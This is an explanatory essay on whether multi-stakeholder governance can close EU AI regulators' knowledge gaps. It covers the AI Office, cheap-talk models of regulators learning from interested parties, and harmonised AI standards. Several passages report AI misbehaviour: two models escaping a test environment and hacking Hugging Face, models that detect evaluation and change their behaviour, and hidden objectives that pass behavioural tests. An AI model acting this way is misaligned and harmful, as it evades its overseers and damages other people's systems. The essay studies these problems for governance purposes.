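# Can multi-stakeholder governance make up for what AI regulators do not know?

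## What regulators do not know, and what they hand to others

AI regulation consists of the laws that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence, and the public authorities that apply those laws. The European Union's AI Act, which EU governments approved in May 2024, is the most comprehensive example so far. It sets conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It also puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. National authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. They check products already on the market, and they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Only the AI Office, which is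 part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the makers of these models, get access to the models for evaluation, and order changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the power to ask for information is of limited use to an office that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A regulator's knowledge gap is the difference between what it needs to know to do its job and what its own staff know or can find out. One way to narrow this gap is multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society (non-state, non-business organisations such as consumer groups, trade unions and rights groups), independent experts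 and sometimes governments jointly advise, write rules or check compliance.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a flaw in third-party software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Judging whether the test environment was well built requires technical skill. Establishing what the models did, and how often something similar had happened before, requires facts from OpenAI's own records. Deciding how much risk of a repeat is acceptable is a value judgment that those records cannot settle.

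Skill is the easiest to get from outside because it does not belong to any one company. A regulator can hire it, borrow it through secondments (temporary postings of private-sector staff) or consult it through expert panels. But it is scarce. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, says the expertise needed for frontier systems is almost entirely inside the regulated firms. Outside experts also take their skill with them when they leave, and an agency that keeps consulting them without training its own staff may become more dependent on them.

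Regulated companies also hold facts that regulators lack, which is called an information asymmetry. Academics cannot tell the Commission, for example, how many safety incidents OpenAI or Anthropic has had. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked both companies for that number, as well as where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

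Even when a company replies truthfully, the regulator still has to verify the reply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and the company must notify the Commission when a model passes that threshold. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that nobody had a method for verifying whether a large model was in training at all. Two years later, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament still complained, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They said the EU should learn to verify companies' claims, including those about computing use and evaluation results.

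Another approach is to make honesty serve the developer's interests. United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* applies the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses first. The developer discloses risks and proposes tests, and the regulator picks the strictest. Expecting this, the developer has a reason to be honest from the start. However, the analogy seems to assume that the chooser can see the whole cake. If a developer doesn't disclose a dangerous capability, it won't propose the relevant test either, and a regulator without technical skill may not notice. Economists have worked out more exactly when an uninformed listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the outcome.

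Expertise helps with questions of value only up to a point. The Act calls for attention to bias in the data behind high-risk systems, but measuring bias requires a definition of fairness, and Reuel and colleagues found no universally accepted one. A statistician can compute whichever definition is chosen, but the choice is political, and the people the system will score have at least as strong a claim to make it as the people who built the system. "The public interest" is also hard to define. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that companies and governments profess commitment to it without agreeing on what it demands, so it matters who decides and how disagreements are resolved. A company's engineers, however good, cannot supply what is needed here, which is outsiders who can speak for the people bearing the risk and a way for those people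 to object.

Regulators lack some knowledge that nobody has yet. Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research in 2024 and found that many requirements assumed techniques that were underdeveloped or did not exist. No safety tests existed for a wide range of risks. Recent models also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), and full access to a model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) and training logs does not solve this. Consultation cannot give regulators knowledge that no participant has, though research might produce it. A regulator that mistakes this problem for an ordinary skills shortage may keep convening panels to little effect.

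### How large the gap is

Most of the public figures concern the AI Office, and they mainly show a shortage of skill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical workers at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Applicants also had to be EU citizens, hiring took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The safety unit had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no regulatory role, had about 250 staff by then, some 90 of them technical.

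The AI Office has grown since, but it is hard to say by how much. In November 2025 it was planning 53 more hires (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). Before enforcement began, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan put the unit at 36 in late July 2026. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Yet a New York Times report from late September still put the safety unit at about 40 (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The 38 may have gone to other units or not yet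 arrived, or the figures may describe much the same group. The office's total headcount is a poor guide to its technical strength, since the European Commission includes lawyers and administrative assistants in it.

There is no agreed standard for how many people would be enough. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Both want stronger enforcement, so their numbers are partly advocacy.

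The office's early conduct is better evidence than its size. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, and has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler, who represents model providers, found the requests more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). None of these figures covers the national authorities, which are responsible for policing most high-risk systems.

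### Advising, writing rules and checking

A regulator that does not know enough can delegate advising, rule-writing or checking to bodies outside the state.

When outsiders advise, the regulator still makes the decision. The EU has an Advisory Forum and a Scientific Panel for the AI Act. In November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company.

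Regulators hand over more when they let others write rules than when they take advice. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards for AI. The standards it writes at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act are called harmonised standards. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, products that meet it have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume they comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Officials can ignore advice, but it is much harder for them to ignore a standard with legal effect, including any value judgement in it, such as how many errors are tolerable.

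Checking a company or its product is often the job of a third-party auditor, an organisation that is neither the company nor the regulator. New York City, for instance, requires employers that use automated hiring software to get a bias audit from an independent auditor. The auditor may be the only outsider who looks closely at the system.

### Capture

All of this brings regulated companies closer to the regulator's work. The usual worry is capture, which *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) defines as the process by which policy turns away from the public interest and toward the interests of a regulated industry. Engstrom adds that people often misuse the idea. It needs care partly because the definition relies on a prior notion of the public interest, which is often in dispute. Industry support for a rule is weak evidence of capture by itself, since industry may have been right.

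Regulatory capture can work through money and jobs, or through deference and friendship, but the more pressing form for AI is probably information capture, which comes from depending on the industry's own information. Wagner (2010), writing on American administrative law, describes flooding, in which parties load an agency with material until they control or at least dominate the outcome, and neither Congress nor the courts make anyone filter it. Von Knebel also describes selection, in which a company shares only the evidence that suits it. Flooding works when an agency has too few skilled readers, so demanding more documents makes it worse. The same demand may be exactly right against selection, which works when the agency cannot see the rest of the file.

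Civil society and independent experts could act as a counterweight if they have the means to read the same material, but often they do not. Public interest groups struggle to match the detail of industry submissions. The evidence on staff moving between industry and government is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average. But there is also evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office.

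### Grounds for accepting the result

Even a body free of capture needs to give people a reason to accept its decisions. Nobody votes for a standards committee or an audit firm, so its legitimacy cannot come from elections. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy based on participation by the people (input) from legitimacy based on results that work for the people (output). Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added procedure, or "throughput", which covers how effective, accountable, transparent and inclusive the process is, and how open it is to consultation with interest groups.

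Opening a forum to the public does not guarantee that it will produce anything, and a closed committee of engineers may write an excellent standard. Whether good results can excuse a closed process seems to depend on the kind of knowledge at stake. Results may be enough when the question is whether a test detects a certain flaw. But people who disagree about how much risk to accept will also disagree about whether the result was good. Scharpf made a similar argument about institutions above the nation state, where participation is weak. He argued that good results give these institutions some authority, but not enough to override interests that matter greatly to the people they govern.

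### Five questions for each arrangement

A list of who sat at the table does not establish whether delegation closed a knowledge gap. Five questions get closer:

1. What did the regulator lack: technical skill, facts that only companies held, or an agreed answer to a value question?
2. Who supplied it?
3. Could the regulator check what it received?
4. What changed as a result, whether in a rule, a product or an enforcement decision?
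5. Who contested the arrangement, and why?

Overseers' ability to check what they oversee probably matters most. Rost assessed six AI governance arrangements, ranging from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, against six criteria from political theory. All the criteria depend on overseers being able to evaluate independently what they oversee. Legitimacy came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. These are one analyst's ratings, however, and Rost concedes that the cases cannot be used to separate the effect of more capable AI from the effect of weaker institutions. Any comparison of so few arrangements has the same problem.

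Objections deserve attention because they can reveal that someone quietly settled a question of values as if it were a technical one. A lack of objections is weaker evidence that this hasn't happened. Cohen and Suzor stress that organising takes money, time and technical expertise, so the people an arrangement affects may not challenge it because they lack those resources.

Counts of participants, meetings and documents are easier to collect than evidence of what regulators learned, but they only measure activity. A large consultation can have an agenda that leaves out everything contentious. Interviews with AI practitioners cited by Cohen and Suzor suggest that commercial labs tend to seek quick, narrow input and seldom let the public help define the problem. High attendance then lets the organiser claim to have heard all sides even if nothing changes. Document counts may be a worse measure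 because, according to Wagner, a growing number of documents can be a symptom of capture. Headcounts at the AI Office are flawed in a similar but milder way, since forty good engineers learn little about an incident if they cannot see the logs.

With each final resolution, Peru's communications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they received and explain why they accepted some and dismissed others, a practice that von Knebel recommends. This kind of record is more useful because readers can see which organisation made an argument and whether it changed the rule.

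## When an uninformed regulator can learn from interested parties

The company that knows most about an AI system usually wants a lighter rule for it than the regulator would choose, and the regulator knows this when it reads the company's submissions. Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether a listener in that position can still learn anything. The basic model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, an informed sender sends a message to an uninformed receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending them and the receiver cannot check them. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies.

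### One biased adviser

Suppose the true risk of a product is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The company knows the number and the regulator does not. The regulator wants the strictness of its rule to equal the risk, while the company wants a rule that is weaker by 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the rule it wanted. Both sides know everything else about this setup.

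An exact report isn't credible here. If the regulator believed the reports, a company with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. If the regulator expected this and added 0.1 to every report, the company would report 0.4, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

A coarser report can be credible. Let the company report only whether the risk is above or below a cut-off, *a*. The cut-off follows in four steps:

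1. If the report is "below", the regulator knows only that the risk is between 0 and *a*, so it sets the rule at the average, *a*/2. If the report is "above", it sets the rule at (1 + *a*)/2.
2. A company whose risk is exactly *a* must be indifferent between these two rules. If it preferred one of them, companies just on the other side of the cut-off would prefer it too, and they would misreport.
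3. Indifference means that the rule this company wants, *a* − 0.1, is halfway between the two rules on offer. The halfway point is *a*/2 + 1/4.
4. Solving *a* − 0.1 = *a*/2 + 1/4 gives *a* = 0.7.

The regulator therefore sets the rule at either 0.35 or 0.85. A company with a risk of 0.75 would prefer a rule of 0.65. It admits to being above the cut-off because 0.85 is closer to that preference than 0.35, which even the company would find too weak.

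We can measure how much the regulator has learned by the fall in error variance, the average squared gap between the risk and the regulator's best guess. With no report, the best guess is 0.5 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two-way report, the variance is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031, so one vague statement from a biased company removes more than 60% of the error variance.

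The company can't credibly be more precise than this. Each range has to be wider than the one above it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here, and three such ranges would not fit between 0 and 1. For a general bias *b*, the cut-off between the two ranges is 1/2 + 2*b*. When the bias is 0.25, the cut-off reaches 1 and no risk level lies above it. At that bias or any larger one, the regulator learns nothing from what the company says.

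By the same arithmetic, the regulator would make a smaller error on average by letting the company write the rule. The rule would always be off by 0.1, for an average squared error of 0.01, about a third of the error that remains when the regulator asks the company and then decides for itself. But to know that delegating was better, the regulator would have to know that the bias is small, and nobody can measure an AI company's bias on a scale like this one. The rule would also always be too weak. Squared error does not reflect the direction of an error, although the people exposed to the risk would probably object to a rule that always erred against them.

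### Evidence that can be checked

Cheap talk is the pessimistic case. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts it with models in which a party can withhold information but can't lie about it. For example, a company might be able to keep a test result to itself but not forge one.

This changes the outcome a great deal, even with only one company. Suppose the regulator assumes the worst about any company that discloses nothing and sets the rule at 1 for it. A company with a risk of 0.9 or 0.95 then does better by proving it. Only a company with a risk of 1 has no reason to disclose, so its silence reveals its risk.

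For this to work, the regulator has to know that the test result exists, that the company has it and which decision would serve the company's interests. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated decision maker may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for one who lacks knowledge or sophistication.

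They also found that the decision maker needs less prior knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The hope behind multi-stakeholder governance largely rests on this exception. The intuition is that any mistake by the regulator would hurt somebody, and whoever it would hurt will produce the evidence against it. An encyclopaedia entry on Paul Milgrom gives the conditions for the courtroom version of the argument. Both sides must be equally well informed and have access to verifiable evidence, and one of them must prefer the decision that a naive judge would reach with all the facts.

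### Several advisers without proof

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines a decision maker who consults two experts, one after the other, when nobody can check their claims. Consulting the second expert always helps if the two lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. Even with opposing experts, one round of advice doesn't bring out everything they know. Full disclosure becomes possible in a longer debate, where they can rebut each other.

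Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, was more optimistic. Most earlier models treated the unknown as a single number, but with several unknowns and more than one adviser, full disclosure is generally possible. An earlier abstract of the paper gives a sufficient condition for one standard version of the model, which is roughly that the advisers' biases point in different directions.

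For example, suppose a regulator must decide how much testing to require and how quickly companies must report incidents. A developer wants less testing than the regulator does but agrees with it about reporting. A security firm wants faster reporting but has no stake in testing. The regulator can ask the security firm about testing and the developer about reporting, and neither has a reason to mislead it. Real advisers are rarely this disinterested, but the mathematical result only requires that each one agree with the regulator on some combination of the issues.

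The model assumes that both advisers know the facts, and that the regulator knows enough about their biases to ask the right questions. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) relaxes the second assumption. Its regulator is unsure of the size and direction of the two advisers' biases, and can choose only from a limited set of policies. Whenever full disclosure is possible in that setting, it can be achieved in a way that punishes small departures from the expected reports only slightly. This matters because two honest experts will often disagree slightly, and a regulator that treated every discrepancy as a lie would do badly.

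In the experiment reported in *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016), full disclosure was a stable outcome in theory, but it occurred only in particular settings. Partial disclosure was the norm, and senders tended to exaggerate. A regulator hearing from AI companies and their critics should probably expect something similar, with useful information and a good deal of overstatement from both sides.

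### What AI companies' opponents know

Civil society groups often want stricter rules than companies do, so the two have opposed interests, but in many cases the groups lack the facts. They know least about systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released product produces user reports, press coverage, outside research and scrutiny from competitors, all without the company's cooperation. An internal system produces none of these, and it may also run with fewer safeguards, since companies use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for research and development.

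Kwon and Casper examined the EU's rules, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Congress as they stood in January 2026. All four left regulators without an independent way to find out what internal systems exist or how companies use them. The federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. A campaign group is in an even worse position, because it can criticise the reasoning in a company's risk assessment but has no figures of its own to compare with the company's.

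Rival developers come closer to having the facts, because they know their own models and their engineers can recognise a weak test. But they are presumably biased in the same direction on how strict regulation should be overall. If so, Krishna and Morgan's result applies, and consulting five AI companies on that question may tell the regulator no more than consulting one.

Business interests do split on narrower questions. *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Learner, 2011) gives examples from American environmental law, where Learner worked as an advocate. Makers of pollution-control equipment joined environmental groups in pressing for tighter mercury limits on coal plants. Nuclear operators and the gas industry, which compete with coal, backed strong rules on coal plants' greenhouse gases. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the firms that build products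 on other companies' models, since they inherit the models' flaws and have a commercial reason to want them disclosed. Hugging Face was in a similar position after the July 2026 break-in. As the victim, it presumably had records of the attack that did not come from OpenAI.

### Claims nobody can verify yet

Some facts about AI systems are hard to demonstrate, even for a party with full access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, divide safety claims by the evidence they need. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain capability, or measure its bias and robustness. But they can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one.

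A regulator can reason "if your product were safe, you would have shown me" only when the makers of safe products are able to show it. If no company can prove that its model has no hidden objective, the regulator can't use a lack of proof to tell careful companies from careless ones. It can then treat every company as the worst case, which would block safe models too, or fall back on cheap talk, meaning claims it can't check.

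An opponent has an advantage over a defender here, because a single well-documented case of deception proves that the problem exists. Critics can therefore usefully search for deception in any model they can access. But failing to find it proves little, so in this debate a claim of safety is easier to refute than to establish.

Looking inside the model may help detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite work with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic tests of concealment, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The method requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, which independent evaluators did not have under the laws then in force. The AI Office's new power to demand access to models may give the regulator some of this access, but it does not extend to outside groups. Seth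 and Sankarapu also concede that such techniques are not yet mature enough to settle such claims on their own.

### When information is the problem

All of these models assume that reading evidence takes no effort, and in them an extra piece of evidence either helps the regulator or makes no difference. Wagner's account of flooding in American rule-making drops that assumption, because somebody has to process whatever the parties send in. Flooding can lead to information capture even when officials are determined to resist industry, or when the dominant companies have no plan to manipulate anyone.

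The law is much of the reason agencies are overloaded with information. An agency must consider everything it receives. A party that wants to sue later generally must have raised its point during the consultation, with specifics and documentation, so lawyers submit every argument they can think of. Courts strike down rules for explaining too little but hardly ever for explaining too much, so agencies protect themselves by writing long, technical rules that are harder for outsiders to follow. As the material piles up, groups with little money drop out, and the agency loses the people who would have pointed out what mattered in it.

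*Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study by Wagner and two co-authors, looked for signs of this in the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on toxic air emissions from more than 100 industries. It found that before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups had 0.7. Industry then submitted about 81% of the formal comments and public interest groups 4%. Changes made after the comment period favoured industry by four to one.

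The contact figures are strong evidence that one side dominated the conversation. The four-to-one ratio is harder to interpret, because industry may have worn the agency down or may have corrected real errors about how its plants worked, and a count of changes can't distinguish the two. Scholars also disagree more generally about how much consultation matters. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West et al., 2021) describes one camp that thinks public comment is mostly for show, because the decision has already been made, and another that thinks comments do inform the final rule.

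The legal incentives are American and may not carry over to the European Commission, but the shortage of readers does, since its AI safety unit has around 40 people. A company could answer an information request with thousands of pages of test logs and bury the one result that mattered. Because the company would have withheld nothing, the regulator could not infer bad news from its silence. Language models make it easier to search that many pages, but also easier to produce them.

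### Filters, funding and rivals

Wagner (2011) proposes several remedies in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, a condensed version of the original article. The simplest are page limits, like those that appeal courts impose on lawyers, and a duty on participants to verify their data. Learner agrees with the diagnosis but thinks agencies could do more with their existing powers by training officials to run proceedings the way a good judge manages a trial. These remedies reduce the volume of information but don't give anyone new facts, and a page limit could even give a company an excuse for leaving something out.

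Paying for the weaker side to take part is the remedy with the longest record. Learner notes that a 1978 federal law requires American states to support consumer groups in electricity rate cases and similar proceedings, or to provide consumers with some other representation. Michigan and Wisconsin have long-standing funds that cover lawyers and expert witnesses. Parties to such cases could also demand documents from the utility, though utilities could drain their resources with objections and delays. Funding for civil society in AI, such as the grants that support its work on European standards, pays for time and skill, but without a similar right to documents, the groups have to argue from public information.

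Wagner's boldest idea is for a small team of officials to draft the first version of a rule without contact with any interested party. Learner replies that no such neutral group exists, that the arrangement would probably be illegal, and that someone should check who pays the outside analysts advising it. Isolation would prevent interested parties from flooding the team with information, but for AI it would also cut the team off from the companies, which hold much of what it needs to know. Such a team might still be a sensible way to decide how much risk is tolerable before companies start arguing about what is feasible.

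Wagner also suggests letting a manufacturer petition for stricter regulation of a competitor's more hazardous product. The two would then contest the facts at a hearing. This suits released AI models fairly well, because a rival developer has the skill and commercial motive to find dangerous behaviour, and behavioural tests are good at proving that a capability is present. But the petitioner couldn't test a model that its competitor used only internally, and companies that feared retaliation might agree not to petition against each other.

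### Making companies speak, and making lies expensive

Disclosure duties prevent companies from staying silent, but how much a regulator learns depends on what companies have to disclose. California's law requires incident reports within 15 days and New York's within 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper. Both laws also require companies to summarize the risks from internal use confidentially and in their own words, but not to share the underlying evaluation data, and neither has an independent mechanism for verifying the summaries. The regulator may learn more from California's protection for whistleblowers, because an employee who disagrees with management is one of the few potential opponents who has seen the evidence. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

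Penalties for false statements can discourage lying in the cheap talk that remains. Kartik studies communication in which lying is possible but carries a penalty, and the earlier example shows roughly how large that penalty has to be. A company that faces a trusting regulator can gain at most 0.01 by lying, since its squared loss falls from 0.1² to zero. Any expected penalty above that, measured in the same units, makes honesty the better choice. The fine therefore has to exceed 0.1 if the authorities catch one lie in ten, and 1 if they catch one in a hundred. The authorities may be even less likely to catch a false claim that a model has no hidden objective, since a model that conceals one can pass behavioural tests, and the fine would then have to be larger still.

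Regulators can also choose what evidence to ask for. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models a system in which a company's penalty depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the company behaved. Such evidence can be useful even if it can be faked, as long as it costs less to produce for a company that behaved well. Dated logs from tests during training are a plausible example, since a company that ran the tests already has them and a company that didn't would have to invent months of consistent records.

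The other way to make a fine of a given size deter lying is to raise the chance of catching a lie, which requires someone who can inspect the original records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with deep and secure access to companies' non-public information. They would check developers' safety claims so that the government would not have to rely on the developers' word or on its own expertise alone. Auditors have interests too, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that their honesty depends a good deal on who selects and pays them.

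## European AI standards: what was delegated and what was delivered

Auditors need criteria to check a system against. For high-risk AI systems in the European Union, lawmakers left most of those criteria to JTC 21, the committee that writes harmonised standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Ombudsman put thirteen questions to the European Commission, whose reply in February 2026 is the fullest public account of how it supervised the committee's work.

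### What the Act leaves open

Article 9 of the Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to run a "risk management system". It does not set a method for estimating risk or a level above which risk is too high. Articles 10 to 15 are similarly general about data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write "essential requirements", and standards organisations supply the technical detail.

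The Commission's instructions to those organisations add little. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas that need standards. On risk management, the Commission tells the drafters to cover everything in Article 9, treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and make the process continuous throughout the system's life. It asks for accuracy metrics suited to particular systems only "where justified".

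A provider of software that ranks job applicants has to estimate how often the software will wrongly reject someone, which is a technical problem, and decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, which is not. The draft risk-management standard, prEN 18228, deals with the technical problem by setting out a process, which the Finnish standards body SFS (2026) summarises as identifying hazards, estimating and evaluating the risks, controlling them and monitoring whether the controls work. According to *AI Risk Management*, a summary by the German standards body DIN, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels.

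So the legislators left the value question to a committee, and the committee is about to leave it to the company that sells the software. A decent defence is that one document covering hiring, power grids and policing could hardly set a single tolerable error rate, and that the Commission's request allows additional standards for particular sectors. But job applicants have no say when the company decides, and an authority that thinks the company's criteria are too lax will have to argue against a company that followed the standard.

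### One standard's route into law

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, illustrates the procedure because it has been through every stage. It sets out the internal procedures that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, covering matters such as who is responsible for what, which documents to keep and how to control a system from design to retirement. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act.

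The Commission made its original request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations and could have refused, accepted it. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final law and extend the deadline. Experts appointed by national standards bodies wrote the draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. Commission officials attended and explained the law, but they had no vote and did not write any of the draft.

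The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. During an enquiry, national standards bodies vote on the draft and send comments, including those they collect from the public. Partner organisations such as trade union and consumer bodies can comment but not vote. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee, the draft failed because too few national members voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The draft's editor proposed an answer to each of the 1,288 comments received, and the committee set aside five days in London in March for the disputed ones.

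The second vote, on the revised text, closed on 11 June, according to iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission then had to decide whether the standard satisfied the law, and it cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

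Since the citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 has been presumed to conform with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the legal requirements, and the presumption applies only to those requirements. It is not evidence that the provider's system is accurate or its training data sound. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

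The failed enquiry shows that the national vote is more than a formality. The effect of the 1,288 comments is less clear, because the total does not separate substantive corrections from disputes over wording.

### Whether the Commission could judge the drafts

In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail and confirm that final drafts comply with the law. For AI, the Commission registered seven officials as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. Their job is partly to catch faults early. In other fields the Commission has relied on outside consultants to assess standards, and it told the Ombudsman that serious faults were then commonly found late, when the only options were to reject the standard or revise it again.

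The European Commission's main test of its own ability came in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from its digital department and its in-house research centre reviewed all the draft standards. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21 had sent six provisional drafts and had received preliminary assessments of five by April. The officials worked from the consultants' checklist, which covers, among other things, whether a standard fits EU law, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could reproduce its tests.

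They found problems, mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. The Commission concluded that the exercise had confirmed it had the necessary expertise.

This is the Commission's assessment of its own work. It shows that the dozen officials can find some faults, but nobody outside has reported how many they missed. The reply gives no examples, but a careful reader with legal and engineering training could spot the kinds of fault it names on the page, such as a vague requirement or two documents that overlap. Establishing whether a robustness test really exposes a fragile system would take different skills, and someone would probably have to run the test. The review is decent evidence that the Commission can tell whether a standard answers the law, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether the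 engineering is right.

The Commission holds that the standards organisations decide technical content, and that it may not interfere as long as they follow the procedure and the result matches the law. This leaves it little room to object that a standard tolerates too much risk when the law sets no acceptable level of risk.

One of the checklist's criteria also fits AI badly. Under it, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 covers how a company organises itself, as Article 17 demands, so the Commission presumably applied that criterion loosely. A smaller slip concerns how closely the Commission monitors the work. According to the reply, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, but the request that the Commission adopted in 2025 requires a report every three. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in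 November without finding maladministration, but asked for more transparency.

### Why the international standard didn't fit

The best evidence of independent judgement is the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. EU policy prefers international standards where they suit the law, so JTC 21 could have saved a great deal of work by adopting this one for the quality-management duty in Article 17. But the Commission compared the standard with Article 17 and found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management systems.

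The reply does not elaborate, but the scope of the European risk-management draft suggests what the difference is. That draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and DIN's summary says that it is not for managing risks that organisations face. These two kinds of risk can differ. A company that sells hiring software may correctly conclude that its own risk is small because rejected applicants seldom sue, but it would still not know how many people lost a job they should have got.

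This finding was specific, and it was inconvenient for the Commission, which needed standards quickly and turned down one that already existed. But it did not require much knowledge of machine learning. The officials had to read two documents closely and see that they served different purposes, which a regulator's own lawyers and standards specialists ought to be good at.

Despite the refusal, CEN and CENELEC were consulting in early 2026 on whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, with no intention of harmonising it under the Act. If they adopt it, a company could be certified to a European AI standard and wrongly assume that the certificate gives it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

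### Why the standards were late

The original deadline was April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, which is one reason the Commission issued the new request. That request, adopted on 23 June 2025, gives the deadline as 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. But in September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat told national officials, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that the deadline was August 2026. The committee missed both dates. By the end of August 2026 it had delivered the quality-management standard and was still working on the rest.

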